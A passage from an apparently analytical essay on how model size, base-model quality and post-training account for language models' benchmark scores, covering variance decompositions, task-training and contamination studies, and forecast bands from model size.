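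The plot has a different problem because it compares every large model with the best small one. In the invented example above, the best chat model at 10²² scores 40, which is higher than the scores of seven of the 15 chat models with greater compute. Yet the best score still rises by 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute. As people submit more models, the best small score can rise but not fall, so the number of large models below it can grow even if the average advantage of size stays the same.

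Zhang and colleagues repeated Hooker's analysis on both versions of the leaderboard. On the first version, which Hooker used, scores on many benchmarks had converged near the top. By the third of four periods, extra compute raised the attainable score little or not at all on every benchmark except MMLU. On the second version, which has harder tests, the best small models overtook many large ones on MATH Level 5 but far fewer on MMLU-Pro and GPQA. Size therefore seemed to matter less over time largely because some benchmarks had become too easy or, as Zhang and colleagues suspect, were contaminated.

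Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, give figures that support part of each position. They collected MMLU-Pro scores for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, then divided the variation among compute, release period, developer and an unexplained remainder. Compute accounted for 32% of the variation across all the models and 45% among 122 models from major developers. After allowing for developer and period, some models still made far better use of compute than others. The model at the 90th percentile of efficiency matched one at the 10th percentile that used 41 times as much compute. By their estimate of the effect of compute, a 41-fold difference is roughly the gap between scoring 35% and 65%. On MATH Level 5 the factor was 186, which leaves even more room for differences other than compute.

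They attribute most of the scores of frontier models to compute, with 77% for Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best in the last. These figures break down the scores of two individual models, so they can't be read as an R² among frontier models. The figures suggest that the highest scores came mainly from more compute, even though many lower-scoring models did well or badly for other reasons.

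Hooker's argument is strongest against fixed compute thresholds. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute major developers needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guessing, fell by a factor of 50 in about two years. A threshold set at the start of that period would have missed many equally capable models by the end. But smaller models can improve this quickly while larger models still outscore smaller ones released at the same time, as the growing effects of size on MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5 suggest.

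## What the unexplained part says about post-training

Size explains about 83% of the variance in the 26 chat scores, and post-training may account for only part of the other 17%. Size also leaves 13% of the variance in the base scores unexplained, and post-training can't have caused any of that. A chat model inherits most of the strengths and weaknesses of its base model, so much of the unexplained variance in the chat scores may come from the base models.

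### How base scores and gains combine

A chat score is the base score plus whatever post-training adds or takes away. Both parts can depend on x, the logarithm of size:

base score = a + bx + u

gain = c + dx + v

chat score = (a + c) + (b + d)x + (u + v)

Here u is the base model's residual, which might come from unusually good pretraining data. The part of the gain that size doesn't predict is v, which might come from an unusually good recipe. Both average zero and are uncorrelated with x. The R² for the chat models is then:

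R² = (b + d)²Var(x) / [(b + d)²Var(x) + Var(u) + Var(v) + 2Cov(u, v)]

The covariance is negative if post-training helps most where a base model was weak for its size. For example, a base model that can't answer with a letter has a low u, and a high v if post-training teaches it to.

In the invented cases below, size accounts for 80 units of variance among the base models and u for 20, so the base R² is 0.80.

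| Effect of post-training | Variance due to size | Residual variance | Chat R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model gains 10 points | 80 | 20 | 0.80 |
| Gains vary at random, with a variance of 20 | 80 | 40 | 0.67 |
| Small models gain more, which halves the slope | 20 | 20 | 0.50 |
| Gains cancel half of each base residual | 80 | 5 | 0.94 |
| Gains cancel half of each base residual and also vary at random, with a variance of 15 | 80 | 20 | 0.80 |

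R² falls if post-training recipes add independent scatter to the scores or if small models gain more than large ones. It rises if large models gain more or if the gains cancel differences between base models of similar size.

Different kinds of post-training can produce the same chat R². When every model gains 10 points, size leaves 20% of the chat variance unexplained, and all of it comes from the base models. In the last case, size also leaves 20% unexplained, but three quarters of that comes from random differences in the gains. An analyst who knows only the two R² values can't tell these cases apart. The scores of the matched pairs are more informative because they show whether the models that did well for their size before post-training still do so afterwards.

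### Dividing the chat variance in the 26 pairs

Much of the correlation between the base and chat scores is due to size, since large models score high in both groups. A partial correlation removes the effect of size by correlating the residuals from the two fitted lines. It also follows directly from the three ordinary correlations:

partial r = (r₁₂ − r₁r₂) / √[(1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)]

With total parameters as the measure of size, r₁ is 0.932 for the base scores, r₂ is 0.910 for the chat scores, and r₁₂ is 0.955. The partial correlation is about 0.71. Its square is 0.51, so the base residuals account for about half of the 17% that size leaves unexplained. The chat variance then divides as follows:

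| Source | Share of chat variance |
|---|---|
| Size | about 83% |
| Base score, beyond what size predicts | about 9% |
| Everything else, including post-training, version differences and noise | about 8% |

Attributing the whole 17% to post-training would therefore at least double its apparent share. The division of the 17% is imprecise, however. If the 26 pairs were independent, the 95% interval for the partial correlation would run from 0.44 to 0.86, so the base score could explain 3 to 13 of the 17 points. The pairs come from only nine families, so the true uncertainty is larger.

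On average, a base model that scores one point above its line has a chat version that scores 0.78 points above its own line. To illustrate the partial correlation, the table uses this relationship to split the chat residual of a few pairs into the part predicted from the base model's residual and the remainder.

| Pair | Base residual | Chat residual | Expected from the base residual | Remainder |
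|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | +1.8 | +2.1 | +1.4 | +0.7 |
| Mistral 7B | +1.8 | +2.3 | +1.4 | +0.9 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | −0.6 | −1.8 | −0.5 | −1.3 |
| DeepSeek 7B | −0.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 | +1.6 |

Llama-3 70B and Mistral 7B have high chat scores for their size, but about two thirds of that advantage was already present in the base models, so Meta's and Mistral AI's post-training cannot explain all of it. By contrast, most of the gap between Qwen1.5 72B's chat score and the score predicted from its size appeared after the base stage. DeepSeek 7B's base model scored below what its size predicts, but its chat model scored above it.

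The remainders differ by model family. All six Qwen1.5 chat models with at least 4 billion parameters score lower than their size and base score predict, while every chat model from Mistral AI, DeepSeek and the Llama-3 family scores higher. Family membership accounts for about 70% of the variance in the remainders, compared with about a third if the families were assigned at random. A shared post-training recipe would produce this pattern, so post-training probably explains much of the unexplained 8%. But a family's chat models may also share a prompt format that suits the tests badly, which would produce the same pattern.

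The base score alone explains 91% of the variance in chat scores, and adding model size raises this by less than half a percentage point. Size therefore predicts chat scores almost entirely because it predicts base scores.

The last two shares are hard to read as "pretraining" and "post-training" for two reasons. Noise in the base scores weakens the partial correlation, which makes the base contribution look too small and the remainder too large. The opposite error arises if developers who are good at pretraining are also good at post-training, because some of the benefit of good post-training would then be counted in the 9% attributed to base scores.

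The separate scales of the base and chat scores don't affect the three shares, but they do affect the average gain and its slope.

### What makes base models of the same size differ

The amount of pretraining data is an obvious cause of base models' residuals, but there are others. Liu and colleagues predicted the scores of their 92 base models from size and training tokens alone, then added other features of the architecture and data. The added features reduced the average prediction error on every benchmark, by between 3% and 28%.

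| Benchmark | Average error, size and tokens only | Average error, all features |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 9.5 points | 6.9 points |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 8.1 points | 6.9 points |
| GSM8K | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
| ARC-Challenge | 4.4 points | 3.7 points |
| MMLU, five examples | 4.0 points | 3.5 points |

The share of code in the pretraining data was one of the most useful features. Models trained on a larger share of code did better on HumanEval but worse on several language tests, and a share of 15% to 25% seemed to balance the two. Architectural choices unrelated to size had minor effects.

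These results come mostly from comparing existing models, which differ in many ways at once, so Liu and colleagues also trained small, 460-million-parameter models on different data mixtures. The results largely agreed with the main analysis. However, some of their features describe text the finished models generated rather than decisions the developers made. Those features help with prediction but are weaker evidence about causes.

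None of the 92 models had any additional post-training, so everything in the table belongs to u. A chat model made from a base model trained on too little code would start with that weakness, and an analyst who looked only at size and the chat score could easily blame the post-training recipe. But post-training might repair the weakness, which is one way its gains could cancel differences between base models.

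### How well base scores predict instruct scores

The correlation of 0.955 across the 26 pairs suggests that post-training mostly preserves the order of the base models. In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) make the stronger claim that pretraining data limits which tasks a model can solve, and that instruction tuning does not remove this limit.

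To test this, they instruction-tuned 90 models from three base models: Llama-2 7B, Llama-2 13B and Mistral 7B. They gave the base models solved examples in the prompt and gave the tuned models only the instruction. Across a varied set of tasks, the scores of base and tuned models had a significant rank correlation. The BIG-Bench tasks were unlike those used for tuning, and the tuned models solved none that the base models had failed.

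This correlation is across tasks, while the one for the 26 pairs is across models. It shows that a tuned model tends to do well on the same tasks as its base model. That could be partly because some tasks are easier for every model, or because some are scored by methods that tend to give lower numbers. The study also has only three base models, too few to show how well base scores predict which of many chat models will do best.

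The tuning was also light, with one pass through 20,000 examples for each model. This reasonably tests whether basic instruction tuning creates new abilities, but it is weak evidence about long reinforcement learning like Olmo 3's.

The choice of base score also matters. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, found that a base model's accuracy on MMLU and similar tests correlated only weakly with its instruct version's score on HealthBench, where models answer open-ended medical questions.

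The alternative tests whether a base model can recognize a good answer, even if it can't yet write one, by checking whether it gives the better of two answers a higher probability. One model wrote pairs of answers of similar length, one that met every criterion for the question and one that broke some of them, and another model checked the pairs. The 28,683 pairs covered medicine, law and finance, complex instructions and creative writing. Across base models with 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters, the score on these pairs had a correlation above 0.90 with the instruct versions' scores on the corresponding open-ended benchmarks.

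Li and colleagues did not hold size constant, so some of that correlation may exist because larger models do better at both tasks. In a linear fit to the average scores they publish for 16 base models, log size explains about 72% of the variance, which suggests that size matters here. A partial correlation, like the one for the 26 pairs, would show how much the new test adds beyond size.

Li and colleagues ran one experiment in which predictions based on size were wrong. Qwen3-4B scored 53.5% on the pairs and the older Qwen2.5-7B scored 41.4%. After both models went through the same reinforcement learning on HealthBench, Qwen3-4B also did better on that benchmark, despite having little more than half as many parameters. Different post-training methods therefore can't explain the result. The experiment covered only three base models and one benchmark, but it is a clear case of a difference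 between chat models that began in pretraining.

### Whether small models gain more

If small models gain more than large ones, d is negative and the chat line is flatter than the base line. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, report such a pattern on Math-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. They counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right, and marked the answers with two grading programs.

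| Pair | Base score | Instruct score | Gain, standard grader | Gain, Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 75.0 | 78.0 | +3.0 | +5.2 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 72.0 | 86.2 | +14.2 | +11.6 |
| Llama-3 3B | 29.0 | 67.2 | +38.2 | +30.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.8 | 73.4 | −12.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 88.8 | 78.0 | −10.8 | −0.8 |
| Llama-3 70B | 52.6 | 59.8 | +7.2 | +3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 89.8 | 95.2 | +5.4 | +3.4 |
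| Kimi K2 | 93.8 | 94.2 | +0.4 | −0.4 |

The Llama models fit the pattern of smaller gains at larger sizes, with a gain of 38.2 points at 3 billion parameters and 7.2 at 70 billion. On GSM8K with eight solved examples in the prompt, the three largest base models beat their instruct versions by one to four points. But the gains on Math-500 don't shrink steadily with size. The smallest model gained only 3 points, and mid-sized models had the largest losses. Log size explains just 5% of the variance in the gains with the standard grader and 18% with Math-Verify. With eight pairs, neither value is distinguishable from zero.

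The gains are more closely related to the base scores. With the standard grader, the correlation is −0.84, so models with low base scores tended to gain most. As a result, the variance of the scores is about two thirds lower after instruction tuning, while R² for size is much the same (0.18 for the base models and 0.22 for the instruct models). This resembles the invented case in which gains cancel differences between base models, though much of the pattern depends on the Llama-3 3B pair, without which the correlation is −0.52.

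Even a correlation of −0.52 may overstate the effect, because the gain is the instruct score minus the base score. If a base model scores five points too low by chance, its gain will look five points too large. Some negative correlation would therefore appear even if post-training helped every model equally. To remove the part of the correlation due to chance, one could test each base model twice, using one result as the base score and the other to calculate the gain.

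A more serious problem is that Munjal and colleagues sampled the two groups differently. For the base models, they started each of the 20 attempts with a different first token, which makes the attempts varied. For the instruct models, they drew 20 answers at a very low temperature, which makes repeated answers nearly identical. The instruct models therefore often had little more than one real chance at each problem, compared with 20 for the base models.

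The answer formats differed too. The instruct models had to write their answers in the structured format JSON, whereas a small helper model extracted the base models' answers from free text. On GSM8K without solved examples, the instruct version of Llama-3 70B scored 58.2% and the base model 90.8%. With eight solved examples, the instruct version scored 91.5%, which suggests that the prompt and format caused much of the deficit. The results are good evidence that a measured gain depends on the test set-up, but only weak evidence about how the true gain varies with model size.

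### How much differs between contributors

A leaderboard includes many models from many sources, so it can be used to estimate how much scores vary between sources. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) made this estimate for more than 4,000 models on the six benchmarks of the second Open LLM Leaderboard. They divided the variance in scores among four characteristics and their combinations, then repeated the analysis with log model size included.

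| Source of variance | Share | Share with size included |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43.1% | 46.1% |
| Contributor | 8.6% | 7.8% |
| Architecture | 4.2% | 6.3% |
| Type of tuning | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| Benchmark and type of tuning in combination | 4.9% | 4.6% |

The benchmark accounts for the largest share of the variation in scores, simply because some tests are harder than others. The contributor's share is larger than those of architecture and type of tuning combined, and it hardly changes when the analysis includes model size. Contributors evidently differ in ways that have little to do with how large their models are.

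The 8.6% is close to the 8% left unexplained in the 26 pairs, but the two figures measure different things. Hardy and colleagues divided up the variance across models and benchmarks together, so differences in test difficulty account for much of the total. Their contributor category also covers differences in pretraining data, compute, tuning and even how well people documented their models, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of post-training.

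The type of tuning has a share of only 1.9%, but its labels, such as "chat" and "domain-specific", are so broad that two chat models with very different recipes count as the same type. Most differences between recipes would therefore show up elsewhere, perhaps under contributor.

The combined effect of benchmark and tuning is more than twice as large as the effect of tuning alone, so post-training seems to change which tests a model does well on more than it changes the average. A composite score doesn't show such changes, so post-training could explain a small share of the variance in the composite but a large share in a single test.

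A further analysis by Hardy and colleagues supports this. They separated a general ability, which affects all six benchmarks, from an ability specific to each benchmark. The general ability rose strongly with size, but the ability specific to IFEval did not. The IFEval ability was much higher in models set up with a chat template, the markers that surround a user's message. Those models also scored lower on the ability specific to MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. Hardy and colleagues suggest that training a model to follow instructions may impair this kind of reasoning. The leaderboard data can't establish this, because contributors who use chat templates may also differ in other ways.

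### Why a gain shared by all models leaves R² unchanged

Post-training could have raised every chat score a great deal even if it accounted for none of the variance in those scores, because R² depends only on differences between models. If every model gains 20 points, the fitted line rises by 20 points, and the residuals and R² stay the same.

Human height is a parallel case. Tall parents tend to have tall children, even in a generation that grows several centimeters taller because of better food. The parents' heights may explain most of the variation among the children even if better food had a large effect.

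The 26 pairs can't be used to detect a gain shared by all the models, however large, because each group's scores average about zero and would do so whether post-training had added one point to every benchmark or forty. The 8% is an upper limit on how much of the variance comes from differences in post-training unrelated to size and the base score, but it doesn't limit how much post-training improved the models overall.

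The intent classification tests by Ganesh and colleagues score base and instruction-tuned models on the same scale. Instruction tuning raised the average score across the seven matched pairs by 5.4 points. Size explained about 90% of the variance both before and after tuning, so the R² values alone don't show the improvement.

Post-training can't raise every model's score by the same large amount if some models already score close to the maximum. A model at 90% can gain at most 10 points, while one at 40% can gain up to 60. If every developer used the same very effective recipe, it could therefore flatten the line and lower R², even though no developer's post-training was better than another's. This is another reason to report the average gain and the change in slope together with R².

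### A design that would isolate the effect

In the 26 pairs, each developer post-trained its own base models, so an unusually good chat model's score could be due to the base model, the post-training recipe or a good match between them. Applying several recipes to the same base models at several sizes would separate these explanations.

| Base model | Recipe P | Recipe Q |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 60 | 66 |
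| 70 billion parameters | 75 | 77 |

With all four scores, the effects of size and recipe are easy to separate. Recipe Q adds 6 points at 8 billion parameters but only 2 at 70 billion. The larger model leads by 15 points with recipe P and 11 with recipe Q. If one developer had released only the small model with recipe Q, and another only the large model with recipe P, an analyst would see scores of 66 and 75 and could not tell that the 9-point gap understates the effect of size with either recipe.

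Parts of this design already exist. Lambert and colleagues compared three recipes on Llama 3.1 70B, and Li and colleagues applied one method to three base models. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026), a fact-checking study, comes closer to combining the two comparisons. It tested whether post-training makes a model more likely to doubt a claim because of the speaker's job. This doubt increased in Tülu 3 70B but not in Meta's Instruct model, although both started from the same base model. It also increased in OLMo-2 32B, which has a different base model but shares post-training data with Tülu 3. The recipe is therefore a much more likely cause than the base model. The study measured a behavior rather than benchmark scores, and the effects were only about 0.02 on its scale, but the same reasoning would work for scores.

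A fuller experiment might use three model families, three sizes from each and four recipes, which makes 36 chat models. Each term in the earlier equations would then have a direct estimate:

- The average gain over the base models, on the same test, estimates the gain shared by all models.
- The change in gain from small to large models with the same recipe estimates d.
- The differences between recipes on the same base model estimate how much recipes contribute to v.
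- The differences between families given the same recipe show how much of a base model's advantage survives post-training.

The experiment would also need repeated runs, because training the same base model twice with the same recipe can give different results. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) notes that the score on a model card normally comes from a single run, and proposes reporting results for the whole recipe instead. Its example with 59 runs took from under 7 minutes to about 2.6 hours of computing, depending on the model, but those were small fine-tuning jobs. For full post-training, researchers may only be able to do two or three runs of each combination. Even two would let them estimate the noise, which they can't do from the 26 pairs.

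Researchers would still have to decide what counts as the same recipe. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) defines a recipe as a bundle of training method, data, selection choices and output format. It compares Meta's recipe with two versions of Tülu 3 on Llama-3.1-8B, and notes that such a comparison can't show which part of the bundle caused a difference. A learning rate that suits an 8-billion-parameter model may also be poor for one with 70 billion, so researchers who keep such settings fixed may mistake a badly chosen setting for an effect of size. A fairer rule is to keep the data and method the same and spend equal effort tuning the settings for each base model.

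## When models are trained for the test

Post-training can raise a model's benchmark score by making the model more capable in general, or by training it on the kind of task the benchmark contains. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) argues that training on such tasks largely explains why newer models outscore older ones that had the same pretraining compute. This training can happen during pretraining as well as post-training, so it can affect the scores of both base and chat models.

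### Task training and contamination

Training on the test task means training a model on data that resembles a benchmark's questions or format, much as a student practises on past exam papers. Contamination means that the test questions themselves are in the training data, so the model may recall the answers. Recalling them would not help it on a test with different questions.

Many developers are open about task training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo were pretrained partly on instruction data, and that Google and Meta chose the data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 by testing their effect on benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method, which selects pretraining data by ranking web documents by their similarity to benchmark examples. Even the top-ranked documents were only moderately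 similar to the examples, so this is different from adding the benchmark questions to the training data.

Competition encourages developers to train for the test. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, treat a leaderboard as a game in which developers are rewarded for rank and can spend resources to raise their scores. They prove that under current rules the game generally has no stable outcome, because some developer can always gain by training a little more for the test and overtaking the one ranked just above it.

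A developer can also inflate a score without extra training. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that one provider tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing one. If all 27 had been equally good, the highest score would still have been about two standard errors too high on average.

### Older and newer models at equal compute

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K. They divided the models at November 2023, because technical reports began to mention task training at around that time. They then fitted this equation:

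score = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here r is the score from guessing, C is pretraining compute, and c is the point where scores start to rise above chance. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of newer models at equal compute. This advantage was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data and tested it again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. Older models gained far more than newer ones, and the gap between them almost disappeared. The table gives the gaps after fine-tuning as absolute values and also includes a later test of instruct and chat models.

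| Models | Benchmark | Gap before | Gap after | R² before | R² after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 base | MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 56 base | GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 36 instruct and chat | MMLU | 6.3 points | 0.1 points | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 36 instruct and chat | GSM8K | 15.4 points | 2.7 points | 0.84 | 0.93 |

These R² values come from the full equation, which includes release date, so they understate the change in how well compute alone fits the scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also fitted a line to the older base models' scores using only compute. R² rose from 0.63 to 0.95 on MMLU after training on 64,000 examples, and from 0.52 to 0.86 on GSM8K after training on 320,000.

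Part of that increase is a floor effect. Before fine-tuning, MMLU scores stayed near chance until compute reached about 10²² operations. After fine-tuning, they stayed there only until about 6 × 10²⁰. R² would therefore have risen even if the scores of models with equal compute had not become more alike.

The result held with the dividing date two months earlier or later, and with only the newer models given the best of several learning rates on MMLU. A more serious objection is that 600,000 mathematics problems can teach a model both mathematics and the test's format. The equal scores after training show that a fairly small amount of training can reproduce the newer models' advantage, but not that the advantage was never real. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the experiment can't explain gains from more recent reinforcement learning.

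### Giving older models the same advantage

If newer models are much like older ones with added task training, giving older models that training should recreate the gap. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues kept the older models as a control group and fine-tuned copies of the larger ones on the same task data, this time for a single pass. At equal compute, the copies outscored the control group by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models had. When both groups received further fine-tuning, the difference fell to 0.6 points on each test.

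They also trained a classifier to tell newer models from older ones using only compute and score. It was right 65% of the time on MMLU and 74% on GSM8K. After the older models were fine-tuned, it was right about 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Task training alone can therefore produce a gap of the observed size. It is less certain that it did, because the training data of most newer models is not public.

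### Adding letters to ARC and HellaSwag

Contamination could also have given newer models an advantage. To test this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag in two formats. Newer models had no significant advantage in the usual cloze format, but a large gap appeared when the same questions came with lettered options, as in MMLU.

| Benchmark | Gap, cloze | Gap, lettered | Gap, lettered, after equal fine-tuning |
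|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 points | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

A model that had memorized the answers should have done well in both formats. The newer models did better only with letters, so they had probably learned to handle lettered questions. MMLU showed the same pattern, with a gap of about 7 points in the lettered format and only 0.8 in the cloze format.

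This is good evidence that leaked questions were not the main cause on multiple-choice tests, but it provides little evidence either way about GSM8K, where models write out a solution and the gap was largest.

### Instruct and chat models

These differences were only somewhat smaller among the 36 instruct and chat models, although post-training might be expected to remove them by giving every model similar task training. Newer models still led by 6.3 points on MMLU and 15.4 on GSM8K, compared with 7.3 and 19.1 among base models.

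Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest the gap is smaller because instruction data usually includes some benchmark data. But they think it is still large because developers in early and mid-2023 trained chat models mainly to give answers people liked. Meta's report on Llama 2, for example, has no benchmark results for the chat models. Developers have since aimed post-training at benchmarks much more directly.

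The R² values in the table can't show whether compute explains chat scores better than base scores. Compute varies several thousandfold among the base models but only about a hundredfold among the instruct models, which lowers the instruct models' R². Several instruct models also share a base model. Within each group, however, fine-tuning the models equally raised R² on both tests.

### What uneven task training does to the comparison

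A rough calculation shows how much these gaps could matter. Suppose size alone gives a group's scores a standard deviation of 10 points, and other factors besides task training add independent scatter with a standard deviation of 4 points. R² is then 100/116, or 0.86. If half the models, regardless of size, also gain g points from task training, the variance increases by g²/4.

| Task training in the group | Added variance | R² |
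|---|---|---|
| Equal for all models | 0 | 0.86 |
| Half have a 7.3-point advantage | 13 | 0.77 |
| Half have a 19.1-point advantage | 91 | 0.48 |

If base models differ in how much task training they have had and post-training evens this out, R² could rise from 0.77 to 0.86. Scores would then follow size more closely among chat models than among base models, even though size had the same effect on ability in both groups. If instead only some developers aim their post-training at the benchmark, R² falls among chat models. Those developers' models also have high residuals, which an analyst could mistake for generally better post-training.

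Something like this may have happened with Qwen1.5. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that its base models beat Llama 2 and Pythia at equal compute, but that the three families followed very similar trends after equal fine-tuning. Among the 26 pairs, the six larger Qwen1.5 chat models scored below what their size and base scores predicted. Instruction data in pretraining may have given the base models an advantage that shrank when other developers added similar data in post-training. If so, the low chat scores don't necessarily mean that Qwen1.5's post-training was weak. This explanation is only a possibility, because Meta also used benchmarks to choose Llama-3's pretraining data, yet Llama-3's chat models scored higher than predicted.

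Task training can also exaggerate the gains from post-training. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that other teams had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. In published results, the fine-tuned versions led the base model by an average of 27 points. That lead almost vanished when Wang and Heckel gave all the models the same short course of reinforcement learning. The course began with one solved example and continued on the test questions without their answers, rewarding each model for agreeing with its own most common answer.

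The scores of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model changed even more. The base version rose from 0.6% to 40.5% on 500 problems from MATH, while a fine-tuned version fell from 50.0% to 46.3%.

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task. But their method is itself a form of post-training, so it may also have taught the base models some of what the other versions had learned. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from a stronger model's outputs, kept its lead while other gains disappeared. *How2Everything* (2026), which tests models on writing how-to instructions, also found that neither learning the format nor memorizing source documents could explain the gains it measured from post-training.

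### How to adjust the comparison

The most direct remedy is to fine-tune every base and chat model on the same task data before testing. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) did this for 61 base and instruct models on 24 benchmarks. Judging by the average rank correlation, two benchmarks typically ranked about 76% of model pairs in the same order before fine-tuning and about 88% afterwards. The first principal component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%, so much of the disagreement between benchmarks seems to have come from uneven preparation.

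A fine-tuned model's score depends on the choice of training data, so an analyst should try more than one dataset. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small model on four different sets of 1,000 reasoning examples, its score on the MATH problems varied by more than 16 points. Their own method avoids this problem and takes less time. For a small model on GSM8K, it took 6.6 times as long as running the test, compared with 32 times for supervised fine-tuning. But it suits tasks with short answers that a program can compare, and works poorly for writing code. Neither method can be used on closed models whose developers don't allow fine-tuning.

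When fine-tuning is impractical, the analyst can add release date to both regressions:

score = a + b × log(parameters) + γ × release date + residual

Zhang and colleagues included date in this way when they estimated how size affects attainable scores. If R² for size alone differs between base and chat models but the gap closes once date is included, a trend over time may explain the gap. That trend might not be task training, because newer models also tend to have more pretraining data and better methods.

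Release date is also an imperfect marker of how much task training a model has had. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues divided their models by language instead of date, those trained on both English and Chinese led the mainly English ones by 9.2 points on MMLU and 12.5 on GSM8K. Giving all the models the same fine-tuning reduced both gaps to about one point. Date is hard to separate from model family in a small sample such as the 26 pairs, because each developer released many of its models at about the same time.

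A third check is to repeat the analysis on benchmarks published after the models' training data was collected. This rules out leaked test questions but not task training, because a new benchmark may use a familiar format. Newer models had a significant advantage even on GPQA, whose creators restrict access to the questions, and on MuSR, which was then new. After equal fine-tuning, the gap fell from 1.4 points to 0.2 on GPQA and from 1.5 points to zero on MuSR.

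On MMLU-Pro, equal fine-tuning reduced the gap only from 3.6 to 2.4 points. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, while most of the fine-tuning questions had four. With six wrong options removed from each question, fine-tuning reduced the difference from 4.9 to 1.6 points, and the gap was no longer significant. Equal fine-tuning therefore works best when the data closely matches the format of the test. Zhang and colleagues found no clear inflation in scores on a newer mathematics test, AIME 2025, which is a competition for high school students.

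### Whether task training should count

Removing the gains from task-specific training before comparing models could seem unfair to developers, because preparing a model for tasks is much of what post-training is for. People want chat models that can answer questions and solve mathematics problems, so a developer who trains for these tasks has improved the product.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues accept task training as legitimate. They compare it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which gave runners an advantage. The organizers didn't ban it, and athletes came to see it as a good way to prepare. Fine-tuning all models equally before the benchmark gives every model this kind of preparation.

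Whether to adjust a score depends on what it is meant to predict. A company that will use a chat model as it is, on tasks much like the benchmark, should use the unadjusted score. The adjusted score is more useful to a company that will fine-tune the model on its own data, because fine-tuning can give the other models the task training they lacked. LM-Harmony, a public leaderboard that fine-tunes every model before testing, is designed for the second case.

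Many people will use a chat model without fine-tuning it, on tasks unlike any benchmark. The unadjusted score may be higher because of training that doesn't help with their tasks, and the adjusted score depends on fine-tuning they won't do. They would learn more from testing the model on a sample of their own tasks than from either score.

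## Forecasting a chat model's score from its size

A forecaster may know little about a chat model before it exists except its planned size. The line fitted to the 26 chat models gives a predicted score for that size, and the scatter around the line shows how far off the prediction could be.

### A 95% band for one model

For a chat model with 30 billion parameters, the line gives a score of −5.11 + 4.14 × log₁₀(30), or about 1.0. The residual standard deviation is 1.3 points, so if the residuals are roughly normal, about 95% of models lie within 2.6 points of the line. The forecast is therefore 1.0 ± 2.6, or −1.6 to 3.6.

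In terms of size, −1.6 is the score of an average 7-billion-parameter chat model, and 3.6 is that of an average one with 127 billion. The band covers a factor of about four in parameter count in each direction:

10^(2.6 / 4.14) ≈ 4.2

Some real models score close to the edge of the forecast range. Llama-3 8B scored 2.5 points above the fitted line, which is about what an average chat model with 32 billion parameters scores.

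An R² of 0.83 may seem to promise more precision than this. But the width of the band depends on the standard deviation, not the variance:

residual standard deviation ≈ standard deviation of scores × √(1 − R²)

Size leaves 17% of the variance in chat models' scores unexplained, and the width of the forecast band is proportional to the square root of that share, which is 0.41. Knowing a model's size therefore narrows the band by 59%, even though R² is 0.83. Halving the remaining width would require an R² of about 0.96. For base models the band is 2.4 points either way, or a factor of 3.5 in size, so forecasts from size are only slightly less precise for chat models.

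Size is more useful for predicting which of two models will score higher. If the two models' residuals are independent, the difference between the residuals has a standard deviation of 1.3 × √2, or about 1.8 points. A chat model twice as large as another is expected to lead by 1.2 points, so it has about a 75% chance of scoring higher. The chance is 91% for a model four times as large and 99% for ten times as large.

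The figure of 2.6 points leaves out the uncertainty in the line itself. The full formula for a new model is:

forecast ± t × s × √[1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(x − x̄)²]

Here s is the residual standard deviation, and t is 2.06 for 26 models. The band is then about 2.7 points either way for a model of average log size (around 17 billion parameters) and 3.1 points for one with a trillion parameters. Even these bands are too narrow, because the 26 models come from only nine families. The calculation also relies on the line staying straight, although the line is already slightly too steep for the larger models in the sample.

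### Predicting from shared capabilities

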